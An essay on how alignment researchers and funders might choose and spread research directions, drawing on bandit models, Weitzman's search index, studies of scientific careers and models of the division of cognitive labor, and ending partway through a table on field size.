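A gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payout rates could be greedy, always playing the one with the best record so far. Suppose one machine pays out 70% of the time and another 50%, and he starts by playing each once. There is a 15% chance that the better machine fails and the worse one pays. The better machine's record is then 0%, and the other's can never fall that low, so he never plays the better one again.

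John Gittins published a solution in 1979. The gambler calculates a score for each machine, now called its Gittins index, and always plays the machine with the highest score. A machine's index is the guaranteed payment per play at which the gambler would be equally happy to take that payment from now on or to try the machine, with the right to switch to the payment later.

Suppose a new research direction has a 20% chance of producing 1 unit of value every month and otherwise produces nothing, and the researcher can find out which in a month. Let p be the chance that it works, and let β be the value today of a unit produced next month. Taking a guaranteed g units a month is worth g/(1 − β). Trying the new direction is worth p/(1 − β) if it works, plus (1 − p)βg/(1 − β) for the months after she gives up and takes the guarantee. These are equal when:

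g = p / (1 − (1 − p)β)

With p = 0.2 and β = 0.9, the index is 0.71. The new direction produces only 0.2 units a month on average. She should still try it, even if she has a reliable direction that produces 0.7, because a failure takes one month while a success improves every month that follows.

Gittins's rule is optimal only if a researcher works on one direction at a time, the others stay the same while she does, and she learns nothing about the others from her results in one. She must also discount the future at a constant rate.

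The Gittins index is usually much harder to calculate than in this example, so many people use an approximation called an upper confidence bound. The idea is to judge each option by how good it could plausibly be. In a common version, UCB1, the score is:

Index = x̄ + √(2 ln N / n)

Here x̄ is the option's average result on a scale from 0 to 1, n is the number of times the person has tried it, and N is the number of tries across all options. The square root is a bonus for options with little evidence. The table applies the formula to invented results for a researcher who has spent a year on three directions.

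| Direction | Months spent | Average result | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Scalable oversight | 3 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 1.79 |
| Multi-agent safety | 1 | 0.40 | 2.23 | 2.63 |

She should work on multi-agent safety next because she has tried it for only a month, even though it has the worst average. If its average stays at 0.40, she will spend two more months there and then switch to scalable oversight.

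UCB1 probably has a single researcher explore too much. After twelve months, any direction she has worked on for four months or less gets a bonus above 1, which is larger than the whole range of possible results. So she will spend her first year or two mostly rotating between directions, whatever she finds. UCB1 makes more sense for someone with thousands of choices to make, because the bonuses eventually become small compared with the differences in results.

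### When only the best result counts

In a bandit problem, the results of all the projects add up. But sometimes only the best one counts. If a company needs a single method for detecting deception in its models, the second-best method may add nothing. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this version in 1979. If an option costs c to try and turns out to be worth X, its index z is the solution to:

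c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is how much the researcher can expect the option to improve on a result worth z that she already has. At the index value, that expected improvement is just enough to make the option worth trying. She should try the option with the highest index first and stop when her best result is at least as high as every remaining index.

Suppose project A has a 0.2 probability of producing a result worth 100, project B has a 0.5 probability of producing one worth 60, and trying either takes effort worth 5. For A, 5 = 0.2 × (100 − z), so its index z is 75. For B, 5 = 0.5 × (60 − z), so its index is 50. The researcher should start with A, even though its expected net value is only 15 (20 − 5), compared with 25 (30 − 5) for B.

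If she starts with A and it succeeds, she can stop, because 100 is more than B could yield. If A fails, she tries B. The expected value of this order is −5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 35. If she starts with B, she should try A even when B succeeds, because 60 is less than A's index of 75. At that point she expects 63 if B succeeded and 15 if it failed, so the expected value of this order is −5 + 0.5 × 63 + 0.5 × 15 = 34.

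The best result averages 44 in either order. Starting with A is better only because it gives her a 20% chance of not needing B, which saves 1 unit on average. If both results counted, she would do both projects and expect 40 in either order. So it makes sense to try a long shot first when its success would end the search, but not just because it is a long shot.

### A million trials on proteins

Few researchers record all their options and results, so it is hard to test whether exploring helps. In *Exploit or Explore?*, Zhuo (2022) found an exception in laboratories that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins under a $1.3 billion NIH programme from 2000 to 2015. Each protein was like a slot machine, and each experimental trial was like a play. The records cover 335,553 projects and 961,260 trials, of which 98% failed.

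The labs explored a lot, and 71% of the proteins got only one trial. They typically tried many proteins once and then gave more trials to those that seemed important or promising, without using a formal algorithm. Zhuo found that a formula similar to UCB1, with lower scores for proteins that a lab hadn't tried recently, predicted their choices best. In a simulation where the labs never explored, they produced 51% fewer protein structures and got 57% fewer citations.

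*Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025), a later version of the study, gives separate results for the four largest labs. This version defines a lab's reward as the structures it found, weighted by qualities it seemed to value, such as novelty and medical importance. The table compares two simple policies with the formula that best described each lab's real choices.

| Lab | Change in reward if greedy | Change if it tried every protein once, then became greedy |
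|---|---|---|
| California | +25% | +28% |
| Illinois | −71% | −43% |
| New Jersey | −65% | −46% |
| New York | −103% | −37% |

The New York figures are the least reliable because dates were missing or out of order for over half of that lab's successful trials. The greedy strategy's total for New York fell below zero because the simulated labs had to use all their trials, even on proteins with negative value.

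Exploration clearly helped in Illinois and New Jersey. Zhuo describes greedy policies as underperforming at every lab, but in California the greedy policy earned about 25% more than the lab's own approach. The best policy there was to explore briefly, trying each protein once. The California lab ran about nine trials per protein while the others ran two or three, but with only four labs to compare, Zhuo couldn't explain why the same policy did well in one and badly in another.

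Zhuo also simulated labs that knew every protein's true chance of success. With these perfect predictions, the Illinois lab's total was 271,166 under a greedy policy and 142,065 under the formula that described its real choices. When Zhuo added large random errors to the predictions, the greedy total fell to 106,942. A policy with exploration had a lower total under perfect predictions, 175,215, but the same errors reduced it only to 166,671.

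Exploring therefore helped protect against bad predictions. Alignment researchers have good reason to want that protection, since neither experts nor AI models have reliably predicted which projects will do well. But the protein labs also knew whether each trial had produced a structure, and could use hundreds of thousands of earlier results to improve their next guess.

### Exploring before a hot streak

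*Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) looked at what people do just before a hot streak, a period in which they produce several of their most successful works close together. The data covered 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors. It measured scientists' success by the citations each paper received in ten years.

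They grouped each scientist's papers into topics by looking at which papers cited the same earlier work. They then measured how widely the scientist's attention was spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here n is the number of papers in a period and pᵢ is the share on topic i. Ten papers score 0 if they are all on one topic, 0.30 if they are split evenly between two topics, and 1 if each is on a different topic. The chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on turning large molecules into charged particles so that chemists could weigh them. He won a Nobel Prize for that work.

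Scientists in general followed the same pattern. When they went from an unusually varied period to an unusually focused one, their chance of beginning a hot streak was 19.2% higher than the baseline. Their chance was below the baseline when they explored without then focusing, or focused without exploring first. If someone's usual chance of starting a hot streak is 10%, a 19.2% increase raises it only to about 12%.

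Even this small effect may not mean that focusing causes success. Scientists tend to stay with a topic when they find something exciting and keep looking when they don't, which alone would make exploration followed by focus look better than exploration by itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they studied only people with long careers.

Scientists were less likely to settle on the topic they had tried most recently, or on the most cited or most popular of the topics they had tried. A researcher who commits to whatever she happens to be working on when her exploration time runs out would be behaving differently from these scientists.

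### The cost of moving far

Exploring can also hurt a researcher's work. Hill and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) compared the journals a paper cites with those its authors had cited before, and found a "pivot penalty", in which papers had less impact the further they moved from the authors' past research. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) note in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* that this is likely because established scientists' expertise, reputations and contacts don't transfer easily to a new area.

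Staying in one area also seems to benefit biomedical researchers. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that a researcher's papers got about 26% more citations when she became one standard deviation more specialized. The advantage was smaller for experienced researchers but didn't disappear.

These results and the findings on hot streaks can both be true because the studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues measured how varied a scientist's topics were, while Hill and colleagues measured how far a paper was from the scientist's earlier work. A researcher can therefore explore a wide range of topics close to her earlier work without incurring much of a pivot penalty.

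The studies also count exploration's losses and gains at different times. Suppose a researcher's papers usually get 10 citations each, and she writes four exploratory papers that get 7 each. She has lost 12 citations. If she then finds a topic where her papers get 12 each, she makes up the loss after six more papers. The four weak papers would count against exploring in a study of the pivot penalty, while the later ones would count in its favor in a study of hot streaks. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper, similarly lists the timing of rewards as a possible alternative explanation for the penalty.

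Changing fields early in a career may set a researcher back less. Xiang and colleagues studied 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American university, where 38.5% of applicants wanted to study a subject other than that of their last degree. On average, applicants who changed subject had a 5.3% lower chance of admission than similar applicants who didn't. Those who enrolled also took longer to graduate. But they published about as many papers, with about as many citations, as students who stayed in their subject. They were no more likely to become stars.

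A recommender who had published in the new subject seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, although on the study's main measure that result could be due to chance. An alignment researcher might similarly reduce the disadvantage of switching by finding a collaborator who already works in the new direction.

Switching topics often is less promising for beginners. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng et al., 2019) found that the most productive scientists switched less than others in their first twelve years and more than others after that. A bandit rule would recommend roughly the reverse, since beginners have the most to learn and the most time to use what they learn. But scientists whose early projects fail are also likely to keep switching, so the switching may not have caused their lower productivity.

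### When the field itself changes

Sticking with a direction can suddenly become a worse choice. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet recognised images much better than earlier programs and started the shift to deep learning in machine learning. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 researchers who had been active at leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. Those who stayed closer to their old topics published more papers, but after 2012 their work had less impact. Researchers who had been successful before the change were slower to adapt to it.

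Bao and colleagues found that most researchers changed direction moderately, although average impact kept rising with the size of the change. Researchers who made larger changes also published less, which may be why few made them. Someone who needs papers for her next job could reasonably make a smaller change than someone with a permanent post.

Alignment is closer to machine learning after 2012 than to most of biomedicine. Perez expects each new model to bring a batch of easy discoveries, and a new model can also make an existing research direction less useful. Mathematicians call a choice among options a restless bandit problem if the options change even when nobody is trying them. Gittins's rule isn't guaranteed to be optimal for these problems, because a researcher's evidence about directions she isn't working on goes out of date. She should discount old results and sometimes retry a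 direction she abandoned, even if she was right to abandon it at the time.

### When failure has two explanations

A researcher may also need to return to an abandoned approach because she misunderstood why it failed. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone looking for a way to solve a problem without knowing how hard it is. If an approach fails, either the approach is wrong or the problem is so hard that even a good approach needs more time. The best strategy in this case is to alternate between new approaches and old ones, whereas someone who knew the difficulty in advance would do best never to return to an abandoned approach.

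Suppose half of all approaches to a problem are sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A month's work on a sound approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard, and unsound approaches never succeed. After one failed month, a researcher's current approach has an 11% chance of succeeding next month and a new one has a 22% chance, so she should probably try something new. But if several approaches fail, the problem is probably hard. Once she is nearly certain of that, each approach she has tried for only one month has about a 9% chance of succeeding next month, and a new one has a 10% chance. That difference may be too small to justify the work of inventing another approach.

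This model assumes that the researcher knows when she has succeeded, and bandit rules need a result after every play. An alignment researcher sees only a proxy, such as a test score. If the proxy makes interpretability look 0.3 points better than it is, spending more months on interpretability won't correct the error, but UCB1's bonus for interpretability will still shrink as if the estimate had become more trustworthy. Exploring is most useful when a trial would produce evidence that she has some independent reason to believe. Without such evidence, she could try every direction and still choose badly.

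### How the time left changes the answer

A discovery is worth more when the researcher has longer to use it. Suppose she has T months left in which her work can matter. Her current direction reliably produces s units a month. A new direction has a 20% chance of producing 10 units a month and otherwise produces nothing, and she needs k months to find out. If she stays, she gets sT. If she tries the new direction and returns after a failure, she expects:

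0.2 × 10T + 0.8 × (T − k)s

The table shows the value of s at which the two choices are equally good. If her current direction produces less than that value, she should try the new one.

| Time left | If a trial takes one month | If a trial takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| 5 years | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 years | 9.7 | 8.3 |

A shorter horizon makes exploring less attractive in both columns, but the effect is much larger when trials are slow. With one year left, a researcher who produces 6 units a month should still try a new direction if she can find out in a month whether it works. If finding out takes six months, she should try it only if she has at least three years left.

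The time a researcher has to benefit from exploring can be shorter than the time until very powerful AI arrives. If she expects such AI in two years and companies need a year to adopt a new safety method, she has only one year to develop the method. And if new models make her findings about a direction obsolete after a year, she has only that year to use them, even if she expects to have ten years for her work.

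Wu mentions an earlier model by Carnehl and Schneider in which a researcher looks for a new approach but may return to her original one as the deadline nears, because she might not find anything better in time.

### Should alignment researchers commit now?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much time they have, so they also disagree about limits like the ten years that Google DeepMind's interpretability team set itself. Someone who expects very powerful AI in a year or two has a strong reason to choose an existing direction now. A six-month search would use up a quarter or more of her remaining time, and a pivot penalty would make her less productive even if she found something better. Perez thinks promising agendas mainly lack people, which also supports committing to one.

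But few people are sure how much time they have. Suppose a researcher thinks she is equally likely to have one year or ten, produces 6 units of work a month now, and would need six months to test a new direction. She should commit to her current direction if she has one year and explore the new one if she has ten.

| Time she turns out to have | Total if she commits | Total if she explores |
|---|---|---|
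| 1 year | 72 | 53 |
| 10 years | 720 | 787 |
| Average | 396 | 420 |

Exploring has the higher average because the researcher has much more time to benefit from a good direction if she has ten years. The possibility that she has only one year therefore doesn't justify committing unless she also thinks a month's work is worth more in that case. Many people do think so, because everyone else will have done less safety research in a world with little time left. In this example, committing becomes the better choice only if each unit of work is worth at least 3.5 times as much in the one-year case.

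The calculation also assumes that the current direction reliably produces something. This assumption favors committing, since nobody has shown that any existing alignment direction will work on much more capable systems. A researcher who commits to interpretability is therefore also making a bet. Trying a direction can reduce her uncertainty only if the trial provides evidence about those systems, and many trials wouldn't.

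AI agents may make exploring more worthwhile, even for people who expect little time. If agents can run the experiments for a six-month trial in one month, a researcher with a year left should explore unless her current direction produces more than 7.5 units a month, up from 3.3 when the trial took six months. Agents won't help as much if the trial takes six months because people need that long to decide what the results mean. They would also make her more productive in her current direction, so she would give up more output during a trial that still took six months.

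The answer also depends on what a researcher would give up. A newcomer who produces 2 units of output a month should try the new direction even if the trial takes six months and she has only a year. Someone who produces 6 units a month in an established direction should look for a faster trial, or let a newcomer run it and watch the results.

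## What happens when many researchers use the same criteria?

A method that helps one researcher choose well can cause problems when everyone uses it. If ten teams rate the same options on the same criteria, they will probably all pick the same one, and the field may achieve less than if a few teams had picked options that looked worse.

### Ten teams and two approaches

Suppose ten teams want a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, and each must choose between two approaches. Approach A has a 60% chance of being sound, and approach B independently has a 40% chance. Each team working on a sound approach has a 30% chance of succeeding, and no team can succeed with an unsound one.

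A team that chooses A succeeds 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3), and one that chooses B succeeds 12% of the time. Any team that scores the approaches by its own chance of success will therefore choose A. But if a teams work on A and b teams work on B, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − [1 − 0.6(1 − 0.7ᵃ)] × [1 − 0.4(1 − 0.7ᵇ)]

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance of at least one success |
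|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% |
| 9 | 1 | 63% |
| 8 | 2 | 65% |
| 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 0 | 10 | 39% |

A tenth team working on A raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point. If A is sound, the other nine teams will almost certainly succeed without it, and if A is unsound, a tenth team can't help. Even a thousand teams on A couldn't raise the chance of success above 60%. The tenth team would add five percentage points by working on B instead.

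The benefit of splitting researchers between the two approaches depends on how the approaches are related. In the table, each approach's chance of being sound stays the same, and only the relationship between them changes.

| Relationship | All ten on A | Six on A, four on B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of them is sound | 58% | 83% |
| They are independent | 58% | 67% |
| B is sound only if A is too | 58% | 57% |

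Researchers can work on many methods that would all fail if one shared assumption were false. For example, two methods that rely on reading a model's written reasoning will both fail if models stop writing their reasoning down.

Adding neglectedness to the criteria can fix the problem, but only if the teams know what the others are currently working on. If they move one at a time, each going where it adds most, six will end up on A and four on B. If all ten notice that nobody is working on B and move there together, the chance of success falls to 39%.

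The teams could do nearly as well without coordinating. If each team chose at random, with a 40% chance of picking B, the chance of success would average 66%. Honest disagreement has a similar effect. If each team independently had a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that B was better, the average would be 64%, still higher than if they all correctly chose A. Safety researchers often disagree about which of two similar proposals is better, which at least makes them less likely to all choose the same one.

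### Credit for being first

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines that the evidence in 1787 favoured the phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51 to 49, until one experiment reversed the figures. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all work on phlogiston before the experiment and all switch to Lavoisier's theory after it. Each chemist's choice would be reasonable, but anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted some of them on each theory. Kitcher thinks geology benefited because a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when the physics seemed to rule it out.

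In one of his models, a method's chance of success with n workers is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance it would have with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. If there are N workers and only one of two methods can succeed, the best number to put on the more promising method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

The ten-team example fits this formula with k = 0.36, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, which gives 5.6 teams on A. Splitting up is worthwhile when there are many workers, when extra workers help quickly, or when the two methods are about equally promising.

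More surprisingly, Kitcher argues that selfish scientists may divide themselves between approaches better than high-minded ones. Suppose only the first team to succeed gets any credit, and every successful team is equally likely to be first. With all ten teams on A, each has a 5.8% chance of getting the credit. A team that moves to B raises its chance to 7.1%, because it will have no competition if only B is sound. A second team would also gain by moving, but a third wouldn't. Although no team is trying to help the field, they settle with eight on A and two on B, which gives the field a 65% chance of success.

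Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this helps explain why science rewards whoever makes a discovery first and gives so little to those close behind. The rule works especially well when a second success adds little for society, as with a second discovery of the structure of DNA.

In practice, scientists who lose a race still get some credit. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that when two teams of structural biologists raced to work out the same structure, the losers' papers got only about 20% fewer citations than the winners'. That is better for the losers, but it gives scientists less reason to spread out. If every successful team got full credit, each would again compare 18% with 12%, and all ten would choose A.

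Competition for credit also fails when a method needs many people before it can work, because nobody gains by moving to it first. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors can help, because their staff move when they do. A team lead in an AI company can do the same, but an independent researcher would have to persuade others to join her.

The scientists in Kitcher's model also know each method's chance of success. He defends this assumption as a simplification of the rough sense real scientists have that too many or too few people are using a method. Alignment researchers may have that sense too, but they would find it hard to say whether a direction's chance of working was 40% or 4%.

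### Racing

Rewarding the first to finish encourages people to hurry. Scientific American lists secrecy and sloppy work among the rule's drawbacks. Hill and Stein measured the effect on quality in *Race to the Bottom*, using a public database where structural biologists deposit protein structures. The database includes objective measures of each structure's quality. They found that structures that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, took less time to finish and were of lower quality.

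The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least partly responsible. Promising proteins might also be harder to work with, which could explain some of the pattern.

If alignment researchers all judge importance by the same criteria and compete for credit, the problems they consider most important may get the most rushed work, especially just after a company releases a new model. Rushed work would be harder to notice in alignment than in structural biology, because alignment has no database that shows whether a result is sloppy. A rushed result can still be useful if a company must decide within weeks how to use a model, as long as somebody checks the result afterwards.

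### New directions that nobody starts

Researchers can also crowd into an established direction even if they don't care about prizes. Mandler (2011), in *Maximizing the value of science*, considers scientists who choose projects in turn, each knowing all earlier results and picking the one with the highest expected value.

Suppose four researchers each do one project. An established direction produces 1 unit per project. A new one has a 25% chance of producing 3 units per project and otherwise produces nothing. The new direction averages only 0.75 units per project, so the first researcher chooses the established one. The other three make the same choice, and together they produce 4 units.

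If the first researcher had tried the new direction, the others could have followed her only if it worked. The average total would have been 5.25 units, because the other three would have produced 9 units a quarter of the time and 3 units otherwise. But they would have received the extra value, while she would have expected to lose a quarter of a unit.

Mandler concludes that less communication among researchers can sometimes help. Someone who doesn't know about the best existing projects may have to start something new. Mandler's example is particle physics in the late 1960s, when much of the field followed a theory called the bootstrap model. A group of physicists in the Soviet Union, far from the main centre of that work in California, kept developing the kind of theory that physicists now use to describe three of the fundamental forces.

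Mandler finds that rewarding researchers for citations can help, but not always. Later papers usually cite the one that started a field, which gives researchers a reason to start one. But a new field attracts citations only if it succeeds, so starting one may still seem too risky. In other cases, rewarding citations leads scientists to start too many fields.

### Followers and mavericks

These models give researchers only a few options. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists exploring a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square represents a way of studying a topic, and its height represents the importance of what a scientist could learn that way. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills.

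Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. "Controls" looked for better approaches while ignoring everyone else. "Followers" moved towards the best nearby approach already tried, while "mavericks" preferred approaches that nobody had tried. Mavericks did far better than followers. When ten mavericks joined 400 followers, the group explored 28% of the worthwhile approaches, up from 17%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks were helping followers who had got stuck. They recommended having many followers and only a few mavericks, because mavericks can't borrow other people's techniques and equipment and so probably cost more.

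Much of this came from mistakes in the code. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) found that the code let followers move to a previously visited square that was only as good as their current one, when they were supposed to move only to a better one. In the flat areas, a lone follower would take one step and then go back and forth between the same two squares forever. The code also made controls stand still 98% of the time in those areas.

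The table shows how often ten scientists of one kind found the tops of both hills.

| Kind of scientist | Original simulation | Corrected simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% |
| Followers | 0% | 79% |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% |

The mistakes affected the controls and followers, so the mavericks' lower result presumably comes from other differences between the two sets of simulations. In the corrected version, mavericks no longer helped followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the worthwhile approaches alone, and only 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed group still explored more in total, but only because of what the mavericks themselves found.

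Alexander and colleagues also tried landscapes with many more dimensions. Copying other people's improvements sped up progress when similar approaches had similar value, as they did on the original two hills. When changing one part of an approach could change its value unpredictably, copying made no difference to the final result. An improvement that worked for one scientist might not work for another whose methods differed in other ways. Nobody knows which kind of landscape alignment research resembles.

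Variety may still be useful despite these errors. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) attributes the original results to implausible modelling choices and presents a different landscape model in which a mix of explorers and followers helps, within limits. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Samuli Pöyhönen (2016) extends the model too, and his results suggest that variety and learning from others help only when problems are difficult enough. Many alignment problems probably are, but a funder can't use these models to work out what share of researchers should be mavericks.

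### Keeping a rival idea alive

Even a field that begins with several approaches can abandon a good one too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how this might depend on the way scientists share results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes his model, in which doctors know that an old drug works 50% of the time but don't know whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. The new drug actually works 50.1% of the time. Each doctor uses whichever drug she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of her contacts.

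The doctors learn about the new drug only while somebody is using it. If they all share their results with each other, a run of unlucky results can lead them all to give it up, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two others, news of those results spreads more slowly, and someone is more likely to keep testing the drug. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were right more often.

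Rosenstock and colleagues found that this happens only in a narrow range of conditions. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the advantage of fewer connections falls below two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time, and disappears if it works 52.5% of the time. The advantage also shrinks as the group grows. With 100 doctors and a drug that works 50.1% of the time, the fully connected group reaches the right answer 99.12% of the time and takes 20 rounds on average. The sparsely connected group always reaches the right answer, but takes 1,977 rounds on average.

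Withholding results is therefore a poor remedy for most fields. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have some scientists keep testing an unpopular option, or require more evidence before anyone gives it up. Either way, everyone can still use all the data.

The best-known historical example has also become doubtful. Doctors thought for decades that stomach acid caused ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that the main cause was a bacterium. Zollman and others blamed the delay on a large 1954 study in which Eddy Palmer, a respected doctor, found no bacteria in patients' stomachs because his method couldn't detect them. But *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) examined papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial explanation. Earlier researchers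 had blamed the wrong bacteria and others couldn't reproduce their results, while treatments that reduced acid seemed to work.

Rosenstock and colleagues still think one part of Zollman's argument is sound: a field needs a period of *temporary* disagreement. When the scientists in his model were both stubborn and poorly informed about one another's work, they never agreed. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* likewise warns that science suffers when researchers are slow to agree on a theory that works.

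Alignment researchers could easily make the mistake in Zollman's model. When a respected team reports poor results from a technique, as one at Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders, other teams may reasonably think less of the technique. But if they all stop using it, nobody will find out whether the first team had bad luck or tried a poor version. A few groups could keep working on it, provided they say in advance what evidence would make them stop.

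### When everyone uses the same ranking

A shared ranking can make a group's choices worse even when it is more accurate than people's own judgement. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), using a model of two companies that hire from the same list of candidates. Each company can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm available to both. The companies choose in a random order, and the second can't hire someone the first has taken.

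Suppose, for example, that two teams will each take one of three research projects, one excellent and two useless. A team's own ranking puts the excellent project first 60% of the time, and a shared ranking does so 70% of the time. When either kind of ranking is wrong, the excellent project is equally likely to be second or third. Errors in the two teams' own rankings are independent.

If both teams use the shared ranking, they take its top two projects, which include the excellent one 85% of the time. If each uses its own ranking, the first team finds the excellent project 60% of the time. When the first team misses it, the second team picks it from the remaining two 70% of the time. Together they find it 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7).

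| Rankings used | Each team's chance of getting the excellent project | Chance that either team gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 44% each | 88% |
| One uses its own, one uses the shared ranking | 40.5% and 50.5% | 91% |
| Both use the shared ranking | 42.5% each | 85% |

Each team does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other team does. If the other team uses its own ranking, switching to the shared one raises a team's chance from 44% to 50.5%. If the other team uses the shared ranking, switching raises it from 40.5% to 42.5%. Both teams therefore adopt the shared ranking, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance, lower than the 44% it would have had if both had kept their own rankings.

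This happens only if the shared ranking is somewhat, but not much, more accurate than the teams' own. In this example, it must put the excellent project first between 67% and 76% of the time. Below that range, a team does better by keeping its own ranking when the other adopts the shared one, and above it, both teams gain by sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists under fairly general conditions, one of which is that a company does better when the rival choosing before it is less accurate.

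The loss is only three points here because the teams can't take the same project, but research teams often can. If each team took the top project on its list regardless of the other's choice, they would find the excellent one 70% of the time with a shared ranking and 84% of the time with separate rankings.

A published expert survey could become this kind of shared ranking if many funders copied its top 15 areas. So could an AI model that many fellowship programmes used to screen proposals. A funder could rate the proposals before looking at such a ranking. The programmes could also agree that some of them won't use the ranking, since in the example the field does best when only one team uses it.

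### AI tools and narrower research

The largest study of how AI tools affect the range of scientific topics is by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, in *Nature* (2026). They used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.6% smaller, and scientists who built on the same AI-assisted work engaged with one another's papers 22% less.

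Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data. Their results are correlations, and scientists who adopt new tools early may differ from others in other ways. Much of the research also used older machine-learning methods rather than today's AI agents. A 4.6% narrowing is fairly small, and a field might accept it in return for much faster progress. But the narrowing also harms people other than the scientists who get the extra papers and citations.

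Language models can also repeat themselves when they suggest ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an earlier study by Si and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. Only about 200 per topic (5%) were distinct. That model is now old, and no one has measured how often a person would repeat ideas when writing 4,000 on one topic.

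Two hundred ideas may be enough for many purposes. If 100 researchers each took one at random and all 200 were equally common, they would end up with about 79 different projects. The risk of duplication is greater if each of them asks the same model which idea is *best*, because most of them may get the same few answers. Researchers may also drift towards work that AI agents do well, because everything else starts to feel slow.

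Bowkis and colleagues raise a related concern that AI agents doing alignment research may make correlated errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws. If five reviewers make independent mistakes, all five will miss a given flaw about once in 3,000 cases. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of each copy's misses come from a shared blind spot, all five will miss about 10% of serious flaws, and adding a hundred more copies would hardly help.

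The same thing can happen when agents choose projects. Agents may soon let the field run a thousand projects at once instead of ten, which makes it much easier to try approach B as well as A. But if the agents all prefer A, the extra 990 projects will also go to A. Using models from several companies could help, but those models may have learned from much of the same text and share some mistakes. A researcher could instead assign some agents to the less popular approach, regardless of which one the agents prefer.

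### When to concentrate

Sometimes everyone should work on the same thing. In the ten-team example, all ten teams should work on A unless B has at least about a 6% chance of being sound.

A small field should also concentrate its effort. With three teams or fewer, each adds more by working on A, because the others will probably fail. Splitting up becomes worthwhile with the fourth team. When alignment had three researchers, it may have made sense for all of them to pursue a direction that looked overcrowded once the field had hundreds.

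Shared tools are another reason to concentrate. Kitcher considers two methods that each make little progress until enough people work on them. If each needs less than half the available workers to reach its full potential, the field should work on both. If each needs all of them, everyone should join the more promising one, because splitting up would leave both groups too small. Alignment researchers who need the same expensive software or set of tests may do best to build it together and then use it to study different questions.

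Requiring replication can also reverse the result of the ten-team example. Suppose nobody should rely on a method until two teams have succeeded with the same approach. The chance of reaching that threshold is 51% with all ten teams on A, but 44% with six on A and four on B, because each approach then has fewer teams that could produce a second success. A company deciding whether to trust a deception detector could reasonably want that second success, even though the second team would get little credit for it.

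The best way to divide teams between approaches also changes as the number of teams grows. With 20 teams, putting 12 on A and eight on B gives a 68% chance that two teams succeed with the same approach, compared with 60% if all 20 work on A. A larger field can check its results and still pursue more than one approach.

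## Is alignment research concentrated on too few problems, and what can funders do?

Funders who want alignment researchers to spread across more problems need to know which problems they work on now. Nobody keeps an official register, and the people who have tried to map the field have counted different things.

### Counting people

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety, compared with about 300 in his 2022 estimate. He listed the organisations he knew of, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed the size of each. He also put each organisation in a single category. Adding up his figures for the organisations that were still active gives this distribution:

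| Category | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical work | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Language model safety | 82 | 14% |
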